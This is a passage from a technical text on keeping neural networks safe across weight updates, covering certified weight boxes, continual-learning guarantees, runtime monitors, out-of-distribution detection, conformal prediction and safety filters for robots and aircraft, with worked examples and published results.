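An interval network has already certified the small network for every a from 1 to 1.5. In the earlier training example, with a target of 3 at x = 1, the third update raised a to 1.542 and broke the requirement. Suppose the system moves a back to the nearest end of the certified range whenever an update takes it outside. After the third update, a is then 1.5, and further examples of this kind leave it there. The largest output is exactly 3, which the requirement permits.

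This works for any examples, in any order and with any learning rate, so the engineers avoid the prediction problem that Chatziafratis and colleagues showed to be hard. But the network stops learning at the edge of the region, so it outputs 1.5 at x = 1 however often it receives the target 3.

### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a *locally invariant domain*. It is a connected region T of weight settings that contains the current setting θ and in which every setting is certified to meet a requirement. Their requirement limits an average. If φ(θ′, x, y) is a penalty for the network with weights θ′ on an input x with correct answer y, the condition is

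E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E stands for the average over the input distribution. In the experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so δ is the highest permitted error rate. The condition takes the worst case over the weights but only an average over the inputs, so a change in the input distribution can break it, as with any error rate.

A region containing only the current setting satisfies the definition but permits no update, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can certify. The safe settings can form a complicated shape. In the version of the small network with a second weight w, for example, a setting halfway between two safe ones was unsafe. The search therefore considers only simple shapes, in practice boxes, which give each weight its own range.

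For a given box, interval arithmetic gives a range for each class's score on each example. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, no network in the box misclassifies the example. Otherwise, the verifier counts the example as an error. The fraction of examples counted as errors is an upper bound on the error rate of every network in the box on those examples.

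This bound can be too high even if every score range is exact. Suppose the network misclassifies one image only when a certain weight is at the top of its range, and another image only when that weight is at the bottom. No single value of the weight causes both errors, but the calculation counts both.

To enlarge the box, the search tries to maximise

size of T + λ · (δ − error bound).

The number λ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit. It grows while the error bound is above δ and shrinks while the bound is below δ. The search alternates between adjusting λ and adjusting the ends of the weight ranges. An error count changes in jumps, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the ranges. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore replace it during the search with the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, but the final certificate uses the actual error count.

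Later training can use any method and any data. After each step, the system *projects* the weights into the box by moving every weight that has left its range to the nearest end of that range. If the network learns several tasks in turn, each task gets its own box, and the weights must stay where all the boxes overlap.

The calculation takes little time. For two digit tasks, the whole procedure took about 43 seconds, including 13 to search for the box, while ordinary training took 16.

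### The largest box may be the wrong one

For the small network with two weights, the output at x = 2 is 2aw, so the requirement holds as long as aw is at most 1.5. The table lists three boxes that satisfy this, all with a lower bound of 1 for both weights.

| Upper end for a | Upper end for w | Area | Sum of the two widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.4 | 1.07 | 0.028 | 0.47 |
| 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.048 | 0.44 |

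The square box in the last row has the largest area, while the box in the first row, which freezes w completely, has the largest total width. Suppose a new task calls for a = 1.4 and w = 1.05, which is safe because the largest output is 2.94. The box in the middle row contains this setting, but staying within the square box would mean reducing a to 1.22. Neither area nor total width can identify the most useful box in advance, because that depends on which update is needed later.

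Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues encountered this problem in their search. It kept finding larger boxes, but the network learned the next task best in boxes found early. Later growth mostly widened the ranges of weights with little influence on the output. They therefore save several boxes during the search, certify each one, and let later training use whichever suits the new task.

Another experiment tested how much it helps to have a few examples of the next task in advance. A network learned one pair of digits and then a second pair while its weights stayed inside the box for the first. Without any guidance, its accuracy on the second pair averaged 20%. With examples of the second pair, the search could freeze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least to that pair and allow the others a wider range, which raised the accuracy to 73%. Without such examples, the best result was 39%, achieved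 by freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 15 to 25 percentage points.

The certificate holds for any future data, but the network may learn little from that data unless the engineers guessed roughly what it would be. If the region is too narrow, they can still train the network freely and verify the result afterwards.

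### Nested boxes for a sequence of tasks

Researchers had already used boxes of weights to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced InterContiNet, which first trains the network on a task normally. It then surrounds the weights with the largest permitted box and shrinks the box until the worst-case accuracy passes a chosen threshold. For the next task, a formula expresses each weight as a point inside its old range, so training cannot move the weights outside the box. The next box must also fit inside the previous one.

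To test this, Wołczyk and colleagues divided ten classes of images into five pairs and trained a network on one pair after another. In the easiest version of the test, the network is told which pair an image comes from. In a harder version, it isn't told the pair and only has to decide whether the image belongs to the first or second class of its pair, so guessing is right half the time. In the hardest version, it has to identify the exact class out of ten. The table gives the average accuracy on all five pairs at the end of training.

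| Images | Question | Ordinary training in sequence | InterContiNet | Training on all pairs at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pair known | 96.3% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Digits | Side of pair | 64.6% | 77.8% | 99.0% |
| Digits | Exact class | 19.0% | 40.7% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pair known | 64.7% | 72.6% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Side of pair | 69.2% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Exact class | 15.6% | 19.1% | 82.7% |

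InterContiNet forgets less than ordinary training, but it performs far worse than a network trained on all the data together. In the hardest test on CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy is only 9 points better than guessing. It does best when given the pair, probably because each pair then has its own output layer, which the boxes do not have to restrict.

The certified accuracy can be far below the measured one. In a test on images of clothing, the network was 95.3% accurate after the first task. With the threshold at 95% of that figure, the certificate guaranteed that accuracy on this task would never fall below about 90.5%. Lowering the threshold to 5% reduced the guarantee to less than 5%, yet the measured accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. The weights happened to stay at good settings, but the box also contained settings with no useful guarantee. A high threshold gives a stronger guarantee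 but shrinks the box faster, leaving less room for later tasks. After enough tasks, the box could shrink to a single point.

Boxes also rule out some common network designs. One example is *batch normalisation*, which rescales a layer's values using averages that the network collects during training. Wołczyk and colleagues had to leave it out because nobody can foresee how later tasks will change these averages.

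### Digits, photographs and comments

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that InterContiNet accepts any valid box, while their own method searches for the largest. In their digit experiments, InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse and took longer to find, at about 52 seconds for two tasks compared with 13 for the new method. The new method's measured accuracy was competitive with that of established methods for reducing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. When the researchers kept between 1,000 and 15,000 old examples, they could compute a new box around the current weights, and accuracy improved considerably on the harder versions of the test.

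The CIFAR-10 experiment started from an 18-layer network and restricted later training to its final part. When the network had to separate animals from vehicles and each new task brought different kinds of both, the method was consistently more accurate than the established methods, but its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy they achieved in practice. This does not count against the method, because a certified minimum over a whole box will usually be lower than a measurement at one point. Still, a box that guarantees 60% is no use to an engineer who needs a guaranteed 90%, even if the network in use reaches 92%.

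The language experiments used models that turn a text into a list of numbers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues left these models unchanged and trained a single linear layer on top of them to recognise hateful comments. They computed a box for that layer, then trained the layer on five other collections of comments. In a similar test, they trained a layer to judge the sentiment of English reviews, then trained it on reviews in other languages. The certificates gave useful lower bounds on accuracy for the original comments and reviews. Accuracy on the new texts was sometimes as good as without a box and sometimes slightly lower.

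These results are encouraging for a final layer, which is the most favourable case. The layer's inputs are known exactly, and each class has its own weights, so interval arithmetic gives the exact worst case for each comment. The experiments provide little evidence about updating the language model underneath. Because uncertainty about early weights grows in the later layers, the search tends to give early layers narrow ranges and late layers wide ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a sufficiently deep network may be almost frozen. That is a serious limitation if the update has to adapt the network to a new camera, since the early layers process the raw pixels.

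### From a sample to all inputs of the same kind

The error bound comes from a finite number of examples, while the definition refers to the whole input distribution. A sample may happen to contain unusually easy images, so the limit for the sample has to be stricter than δ. Let N be the number of independently drawn examples and β the accepted chance of a false certificate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, the worst-case error on the sample may be at most

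δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence from 10,000 images, the engineers subtract √(4.605 / 20,000) ≈ 1.52 percentage points from the 5% limit. The sample error may then be at most 3.48%, or 348 images.

| Examples | Highest permitted error on the sample |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.20% |
| 10,000 | 3.48% |
| 100,000 | 4.52% |

With fewer than 922 examples, the formula cannot certify an error rate of at most 5%, even if the sample contains no errors. This is partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose when errors are rare. An exact binomial calculation would need only 90 examples if the sample contained no errors, and with 10,000 examples it would permit a sample error of about 4.5%.

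One sample of images can cover infinitely many networks because the verifier counts an image as an error if any network in the box might misclassify it. If such images make up at most 5% of the distribution, every network in the box has an error rate of at most 5%. Later training can reuse the same images without affecting the guarantee.

However, the engineers must fix the box before they draw the sample used for certification. The search enlarges the box until the error bound on its examples just meets the limit. If those examples come from the certification sample, the search can expand the ranges in directions that are harmless for those images but harmful for others. The error bound from that sample is then too low.

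*Provably Safe Model Updates* does not fully meet this condition. Its discussion of sampling requires examples held out from training, but its main algorithm uses the same dataset to train the network and to search for the box. The paper does not describe a fresh sample for the final certificate. As described, the certificates establish a worst-case accuracy on the examples used, and the 99% confidence does not apply to new ones. InterContiNet has the same weakness because Wołczyk and colleagues compute its guarantees on the training set.

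If data is plentiful, the engineers can solve this by setting aside a sample, choosing the box without it, and using it only for the certificate. To certify ten saved boxes on the same sample and choose among them later, they can divide β by ten. For 10,000 examples, this lowers the permitted error from 3.48% to 3.14%.

### Control policies

If a controller can face only a finite number of situations, engineers can check all of them instead of a sample. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies locally invariant domains to *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. The method assumes that someone can tell, for every state and action, whether the action might lead directly to an unsafe state.

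One test environment used by Anisimov and colleagues is a frozen lake divided into squares, some of which are holes. The network receives the agent's position and chooses one of four directions. The researchers list every state in which at least one move could end in a hole and require the network's preferred move in each of those states to be safe.

The preferred move can switch abruptly, so the search uses the total probability that the network gives to safe moves. If a state has M safe moves, this total must exceed M/(M + 1). With three safe moves and one unsafe move, for example, the safe moves must together have more than 75%. The most likely safe move then has more than 25% and the unsafe move has less, so the network prefers a safe move. The condition is stricter than necessary, but it allows the search to find a box in which every network is safe.

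After finding the box, the researchers moved the holes and trained the network on the new layout. The table compares three ways of updating the network, with figures averaged over repeated training runs. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task but sets no firm limit on those changes.

| Lake | Update | Old layout: states with a safe choice | Old layout: runs without a fall | New layout: goal reached |
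|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | Unrestricted | 53% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | EWC | 67% | 30% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | Unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The first column of results counts only states in which some move is dangerous. SafeAdapt preserved safety on the old layout in every run, as the proof guarantees. On the larger lake, it sometimes failed to learn the new layout, possibly because the box contained no good solution or because training did not find one. The experiments used the same network for every lake size, and a larger network might do better.

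The guarantee holds regardless of how often each state occurs or where the agent starts, so it is stronger than an average error rate. But it requires a complete list of dangerous states, which nobody could write for a robot that chooses its actions from camera images.

The guarantee also covers only the old layout. The network's input includes the number of the current task, so the certified inputs do not occur while the agent is on the new layout. An updated agent could walk into a hole in the new layout without violating anything Anisimov and colleagues proved. The same limitation applies to the image and language experiments. If engineers update a delivery robot because it performs badly in fog, a box computed from clear images guarantees that the robot will still work in clear weather but gives no guarantee for fog.

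The engineers could not solve this by adding foggy images to the original requirement, because the box surrounds the current weights and so the current network must already meet the requirement. This kind of region can preserve what a network does well, but somebody has to check separately that the update achieved its purpose.

### Updates that fit inside the released file

Interval bounds over all the weights of a large language model are far too loose to be useful. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different limit for these models, based on how manufacturers compress them. A compressed model often stores each weight as a four-bit code for one of 16 values, plus a scale shared by a group of weights. Liu and colleagues call the range of numbers that round to a weight's code its *cell*. They let training move each weight only within its cell, and they store the changes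 in a separate file. Rounding the updated weights with the original scales reproduces the released codes exactly, and deleting the file restores the original model.

The method stored between 83% and 99% of a set of facts in published versions of two model families. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model went through six updates, and all 6.9 billion restricted weights still rounded to the stored codes after each one. But the procedure issued a new compressed file after every second update because the cells had little room left. Even so, the share of new facts the model could recall immediately after learning them fell from 76% at the first update to 38% at the last.

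The cells form a box of weights, so the proposal resembles a locally invariant domain, but nobody has certified the networks in the box. Suppose a file stores the small network's two weights as whole numbers, with a = w = 1. If an update raises both to 1.4, they still round to 1 and the file is unchanged, but the largest output is now 2 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 3.92, above the limit of 3.

Liu and colleagues do not claim that tests of the released model carry over to the updated one, and they report a failed update whose weights all lay inside their cells. The updated model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 2.1 million, while the released model scored about 11 and 29 on two collections of text. Since the box contains this failed model, no verifier could prove good performance for the whole box, however precise its bounds.

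Successful updates also lowered the model's scores. Over a cycle of six updates, it lost 13.7 points on one standard test of language understanding and between 3.0 and 4.7 points on three others. The method lets a manufacturer reliably undo an update and identify the exact version it started from. That is useful for keeping records, but it does not replace a certificate for the updated model.

In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) estimate the risk of forgetting before training starts, without limiting how the weights can change. For each fact that a language model should keep, they make small changes to the weights and measure how the model's margin for the correct answer changes. They use these measurements to calculate an upper bound on the chance that the planned training will make the model forget the fact.

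A simple version of the bound assumes that the responses stay the same throughout training, and it failed in 14 of 112 test conditions. A more cautious version held in all of them, but it certifies only facts whose responses change by less than their margin. The mathematics behind both versions applies to a linear approximation, not the actual model, so Su and Zhang had to test the predictions on new training runs.

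### Rules for frozen and changing models

Regulators face the same choice between approving one fixed model and approving a range of future changes. In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled device software, the plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

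Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues read the American approach as requiring proof in advance that updates are safe, and they present their method as a way to provide that proof. The guidance calls for the manufacturer to test each updated model against criteria set out in the plan, but it does not call for a mathematical proof about every possible update. A certified region could support such a plan by guaranteeing that performance on the original task will not fall below a stated level. The manufacturer would still have to test whether the update made the intended improvement.

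The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a similar rule for high-risk systems, which need a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this description should include the technical solutions that keep the system in compliance. Projecting every update into a certified region could be one such solution, although the Act does not mention the technique. A certificate for average accuracy would cover only part of compliance, since the Act also has other requirements, such as human oversight and cybersecurity.

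European aviation guidance is stricter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen afterwards. An aircraft system that learns in flight would therefore fall outside the guidance, even with a sound certificate for a region of weights. A manufacturer could still train a new version on the ground within the certified region, freeze its weights and submit it for approval.

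## Monitors, statistical guarantees and fallbacks

A frozen model with a valid certificate can still receive inputs that the certificate does not cover, and a model that changes may have no valid certificate. Some protections don't require a new proof of the network. A monitor can check whether the old proof applies to the current input, a statistical method can attach an error rate to the network's outputs, and a filter can block dangerous actions regardless of what the network outputs. All of them need a plan for when a check fails. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which the monitor's verdict can activate a *fallback*, which might mean braking or handing control to a person.

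### Checking whether the proof applies

If a certificate's input set X is a list of ranges, the monitor only has to check that each input value is within its range. For an ACAS Xu network, it checks five measurements, and an input that passes is guaranteed to produce an acceptable output, barring sensor and rounding errors. The same check is useless for camera images, because a new image almost never lies in a certified neighbourhood of an old one.

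Engineers can move the check inside the network instead, as Cheng and Yan did on their small vehicle. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, explain the method. The engineers choose a layer, run the whole dataset through the network, and record two numbers for each neuron i in that layer:

m_i = smallest recorded value − δ and M_i = largest recorded value + δ,

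where δ is a small buffer. A verifier then proves that every combination of values within these ranges leads to an acceptable output. It only analyses the layers after the chosen one, and nobody has to describe the images. During operation, the monitor checks whether every neuron's value lies between m_i and M_i. If one doesn't, the system has no proof for that input.

Suppose the recorded inputs of the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ran from −1.2 to 1.4. With δ = 0.1, the upper limits for the two hidden neurons are 1.5 and 1.3. Any input that passes the monitor therefore produces an output of at most 2.8, which meets the requirement that outputs stay at or below 3. The input 1.45 passes although it lies outside the recorded range. The input 1.8 triggers an alarm even though its output, 1.8, meets the requirement.

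As with the templates described earlier, this proof still holds after updates to the chosen layer or any layer before it, and the monitor keeps checking the values those layers produce. Updating a later layer requires a new proof.

A single range per neuron can also allow combinations of values that were never recorded. If all recorded inputs lie near −2 or near 2, the hidden values lie near (0, 2) or (2, 0), but the box formed by these ranges also contains (2, 2), which would give an output of 4. Cheng and colleagues describe a refinement that groups similar values and gives each group its own box. Two small boxes would exclude (2, 2), and the proof would succeed.

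### Guessing whether an image is unfamiliar

A range monitor checks exactly whether values fall inside set ranges. An image can pass this check without resembling the training data, since random noise might also produce values inside every range. *Out-of-distribution detection* estimates, with some error rate, whether an input comes from a different source than the training data.

Unfamiliar inputs can occur even under the conditions a system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions on which safety claims depend, from the smaller region that the network has learned well. For example, a robot's operational design domain may include fog even though its training images contain hardly any.

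*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes an early monitor that records which neurons in a layer are active for each correctly classified training image. The *comfort zone* of a class contains the patterns recorded for that class and all patterns that differ from one of them in at most γ neurons. If the only recorded pattern is 1101 and γ = 1, the zone also contains 0101, 1001, 1111 and 1100. The monitor warns when the network assigns a class to an image whose pattern lies outside that class's zone. If the pattern lies inside the zone, the classification may still be wrong.

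Other detectors rely on the network's confidence, which can be badly misplaced. Cheng and colleagues tested a network trained on handwritten digits on 10,000 pictures of clothing. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that small improvements will not fix this. A classifier learns only the features that separate its own classes, which may not include the features that would distinguish an input from outside those classes. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then measured how far the internal features of dog pictures lay from those of the training images. A random dog picture was farther away than a random picture from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

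Li and colleagues improved a standard distance method by more than 10 percentage points on average in larger networks by discarding unhelpful features. But they needed the unfamiliar images themselves to choose which features to keep, and a selection that worked for one collection made detection worse on others.

### What no detector can do

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when a learning algorithm trained only on familiar examples can approach the best possible detector as the number of examples grows. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources. One obstacle is overlap between the sources, because if both can produce the same image, a detector can't tell from the image alone which source it came from.

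Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, Fang and colleagues show that detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to tell them apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, if there are infinitely many possible inputs, the familiar ones can always be spread so widely that a given number of examples leaves large gaps, where unfamiliar inputs may lie. If there are finitely many, the examples eventually fill the gaps. This is of little practical help for cameras, whose possible images are finite in number but far too numerous to sample.

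These theorems apply to detectors that must succeed in every case, and real cases can be easier. Fang and colleagues also prove that detection is learnable under certain conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of success, which lets the number of examples needed differ from case to case. An engineer may then know that enough data would solve the problem, but not how much data that is.

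### Error rates in 2026

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures from a standard test set that show none of its 1,000 classes, despite being labelled as if they did. One labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, a small fish. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it accepted 95% of the familiar images, then counted how many of the 655 it also accepted. Every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51%. Among classifiers trained on labelled images, the lowest rate was 64.4%.

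These pictures are harder than average because they had already misled the people who checked the original labels. The best error rate was lower by a factor of 3.8 on NINCO, an earlier collection. In *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 22 detectors and concluded that reliable detection remains unsolved even for objects and scenes very different from the training classes, which should be easier to detect. They photographed objects such as grains, nuts, glass and stones in free fall through a sorting machine, against a constant background.

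When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and a detector accepts 64.4% of those and 95% of the rest. If it raises an alarm for each image it rejects, about 36 alarms are correct and 495 are false, so only about one in 15 is correct.

### Monitors on a landing approach

A safety engineer cares more about undetected errors than unfamiliar images, because an unfamiliar image does no harm if the network handles it correctly. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) measured undetected errors for a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an error when the network missed the runway or drew its box too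 inaccurately.

One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the range for a normal landing. Another checked the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied its pixel values are) and number of edges. A third compared values in the network's last layer with recorded ranges, but without a proof of what those values lead to.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
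|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image appearance | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Recorded ranges | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 40.8% of all images. They accepted wrong results for 10.5% of all images, compared with 12.0% if the same share had been rejected at random. A pilot would have had little more reason to trust an accepted result than an unmonitored one. Dario and colleagues consider the number of false alarms too high for safety-critical use.

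The monitors differed more on artificially degraded images. Under the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The recorded ranges caught errors on only 4.7% of images, while the appearance monitor rejected every image. In the densest fog, the appearance monitor missed errors on only 1.2% of images, but it rejected another 66.6% even though the network was right on them. It did much worse on medium frosted-glass blur, where it missed errors on 32.7% of images. Engineers would therefore have to know which kind of degradation to expect before relying on the appearance monitor.

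### Sets of answers with a chosen error rate

While a monitor accepts or rejects a single answer, *conformal prediction* outputs a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any network because it uses only the network's outputs on labelled examples not used in training.

For each of n such examples, let the score be 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct answer, so a high score means a bad prediction. To miss the right answer at most a share α of the time, the engineers sort the scores and take the one at position

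(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

as the threshold q. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score is at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.7, the set contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. If the network gives 0.55 to "clear road", 0.35 to "lorry" and 0.10 to "pedestrian", the set is {clear road, lorry}, and a cautious robot would brake.

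The guarantee requires the old examples and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's true score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the scores, apart from ties. It has a 90% chance of falling within the first 90 positions however poor the network is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

After a weight update, the engineers can run the same examples through the new network and compute a new threshold. For 99 examples this takes 99 runs of the network, while a verifier might take hours. They must keep these examples out of the update's training data, or the new scores will look better than they should.

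The 90% is an average over images, so it depends on the mix of images, as an error rate does. If the sets contain the right answer for 92% of daytime images and 52% of night images, the average falls from 90% to 72% when the share of night images rises from 5% to 50%. New kinds of images can lower it further, as in the 2026 experiment on corrupted photographs described earlier.

The landing experiment shows that a rejection rate set on old images can be wrong for new ones. Dario and colleagues set the appearance monitor's limits using curves fitted to the training images. With their example cutoff of 1% of those images at each end of each property, the monitor would reject at most 8% of new images from the same source. It rejected 19.1% of the test images before any artificial degradation. The test images showed different runways and included aircraft positions that the training images left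 out. Imperfectly fitted curves may also explain part of the difference.

### Adjusting the sets during operation

If the right answer becomes known soon after each prediction, the system can correct the size of its sets as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let α be the target miss rate and α_t the rate that the method uses at step t. Let err_t be 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. The update is

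α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where γ sets the size of the correction. A lower α_t gives larger sets.

Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, with α₁ = 0.1. If the first set misses,

α₂ = 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055,

so the next set is larger. If that one contains the right answer,

α₃ = 0.055 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.06.

Each success adds 0.005 to α_t, so nine successes undo one miss. After three misses in a row from the start, α_t is −0.035. The method then outputs every possible answer, which cannot miss but does not help a robot.

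The corrections bound the average miss rate without any assumption about the data. Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ(Tα − total number of misses).

The left side stays bounded, because α_t can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ. Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

In the example this is 19/T, so after 1,000 steps the miss rate lies between 8.1% and 11.9%. In Gibbs and Candès's original test on four share prices, the miss rate stayed much closer to its target with the updates than with a fixed α.

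A guarantee on the average miss rate does not protect any single decision. For example, a robot might predict a person's wrist position and learn the true position one camera frame later. If the person makes one sudden movement every ten frames, and the prediction set misses only those movements, the miss rate is 10%. A method with a 10% target would meet it while failing every time the person moved suddenly. The method also adjusts only after a miss, which may already have caused a collision.

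A camera system that recognises pedestrians usually has no correct answers to check its output against while it operates. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, identifies this lack of ground truth as a general limit on run-time monitoring.

### When the change has a known limit

Engineers who don't receive the right answers can still keep a guarantee if they know how far the input distribution may move. One measure is the *total variation distance*, the most that any event's probability can differ between two distributions. If this distance is at most ε, a set with 90% coverage on the old distribution has at least 90% − ε on the new one. To keep 90% coverage with ε = 0.05, the engineers aim for 95% on the old distribution.

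In the day and night example, the share of night images rises from 5% to 50%, a distance of 0.45. The guaranteed coverage falls to 45%, although the true coverage is 72%. If all the new images are of a kind that never occurred before, the distance is 1 and no guarantee remains.

Under that measure, a slightly darker street counts as completely new. Another approach allows small changes in every image as well as large changes in a few. Suppose a share ρ of the images may change arbitrarily, while the score of every other image rises by at most d. The engineers take the threshold for a miss rate of α − ρ and add d. With 99 examples, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, they add d to the 95th smallest score instead of using the 90th. If the score has a Lipschitz constant L, moving an image by a distance r changes its score by at most L·r, so L·r can serve as d.

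Engineers must choose ε, ρ and d before deployment, which is difficult because past images can help them estimate plausible values but cannot rule out a larger change next winter. An offline proof requires engineers to state which inputs may occur, and a bounded-shift guarantee requires them to state how much future data may differ from past data. If they guess too low, the guarantee fails without warning, while too high a guess may produce sets that contain nearly every answer.

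### Filters that check each action

A *safety filter* checks only the action a network proposes, not how the network chose it. A very simple filter is 3 − ReLU(3 − g(x)), which caps the output of any network g at 3. For a moving robot, the filter must also check where the action leads.

Take a delivery robot that drives towards a wall at speed v, with a distance d left. If its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The room left over after a full stop is

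h = d − v²/(2b),

and the robot can avoid the wall as long as h is at least zero. Before each step of 0.1 seconds, the filter calculates what h would be after the proposed acceleration. If h would fall below zero, a *backup controller* brakes fully instead. The table shows the verdicts for v = 1, d = 0.4 and b = 2.

| Proposed acceleration | Speed after | Distance after | h after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
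| +1 | 1.1 | 0.295 | −0.0075 | brake instead |
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.300 | 0.05 | allowed |
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.15 | allowed |

A gentler filter would replace the first proposal by the nearest permitted one, an acceleration of about 0.87.

Full braking leaves h unchanged, because the robot moves forward by exactly as much as its stopping distance shrinks. So if h starts at zero or above, it stays there, whether the filter allows the network's action or applies full braking. This argument does not depend on the network's weights, so it holds after retraining, compression or a memory fault, and even if an attacker replaces the whole network, provided that none of these can alter the filter. However, the filter does not make a bad network useful. If the network always proposed accelerating, the robot would end up stopped in front of the wall.

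A filter requires only that, from every safe state, at least one available action leads to another safe state. This is weaker than the conditions on the barrier functions that Henzinger and colleagues checked on their satellite. Those conditions describe what one particular controller does, so replacing the controller would require checking them again.

In the frozen-lake experiment of 2026, a filter using Anisimov and colleagues' list of risky moves would have had to replace the freely retrained network's choice in about half of the old layout's dangerous states. Such a filter would have allowed the network to train freely, but the experiment did not test whether the filtered agent would still reach its goal. A new layout would require a new list of risky moves but no new proof about the network.

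### What a filter relies on

The robot's guarantee depends on its model of the brakes. *Science of Safe AI* notes that control engineers have traditionally guaranteed safety in the sense that a system stays within a safe set under nominal conditions. On a wet floor, b may be 1 instead of 2. If the robot then starts braking 0.3 metres from the wall at 1 metre per second, it needs 0.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at 0.63 metres per second. Engineers can use the lowest value of b they think possible, but the robot will then brake earlier on dry floors too.

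The filter also depends on an accurate measurement of the robot's state. If the sensor reports 0.40 metres when the true distance is 0.34, the filter lets the robot keep its speed for another step, after which it has one centimetre too little room to stop. Subtracting the largest possible sensor error from every reading solves this, provided that error is known. A laser scanner may have a well-established error limit, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images has none without a separate proof. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the filter will calculate as if the road were empty. Changing the network's weights can therefore still make the filter unsafe.

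Finally, a safe action must always be available, and the system must start it in time. In Henzinger and colleagues' 2025 satellite test, the online verifier found far more violations when it checked further ahead. If every violation triggered a fallback, a satellite that needs 4 seconds of warning would abandon its approach in about 1.5% of cases, while one that needs 20 seconds would do so in about half.

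Stopping is a good fallback for a delivery robot in an empty corridor. A vehicle that stops on a motorway may cause a collision, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. When the runway detector fails during an approach, the crew or the autopilot may have to climb away and try again, which requires enough height, engine power and fuel. Before each descent command, a filter for landing would have to check that the aircraft could still climb away afterwards.
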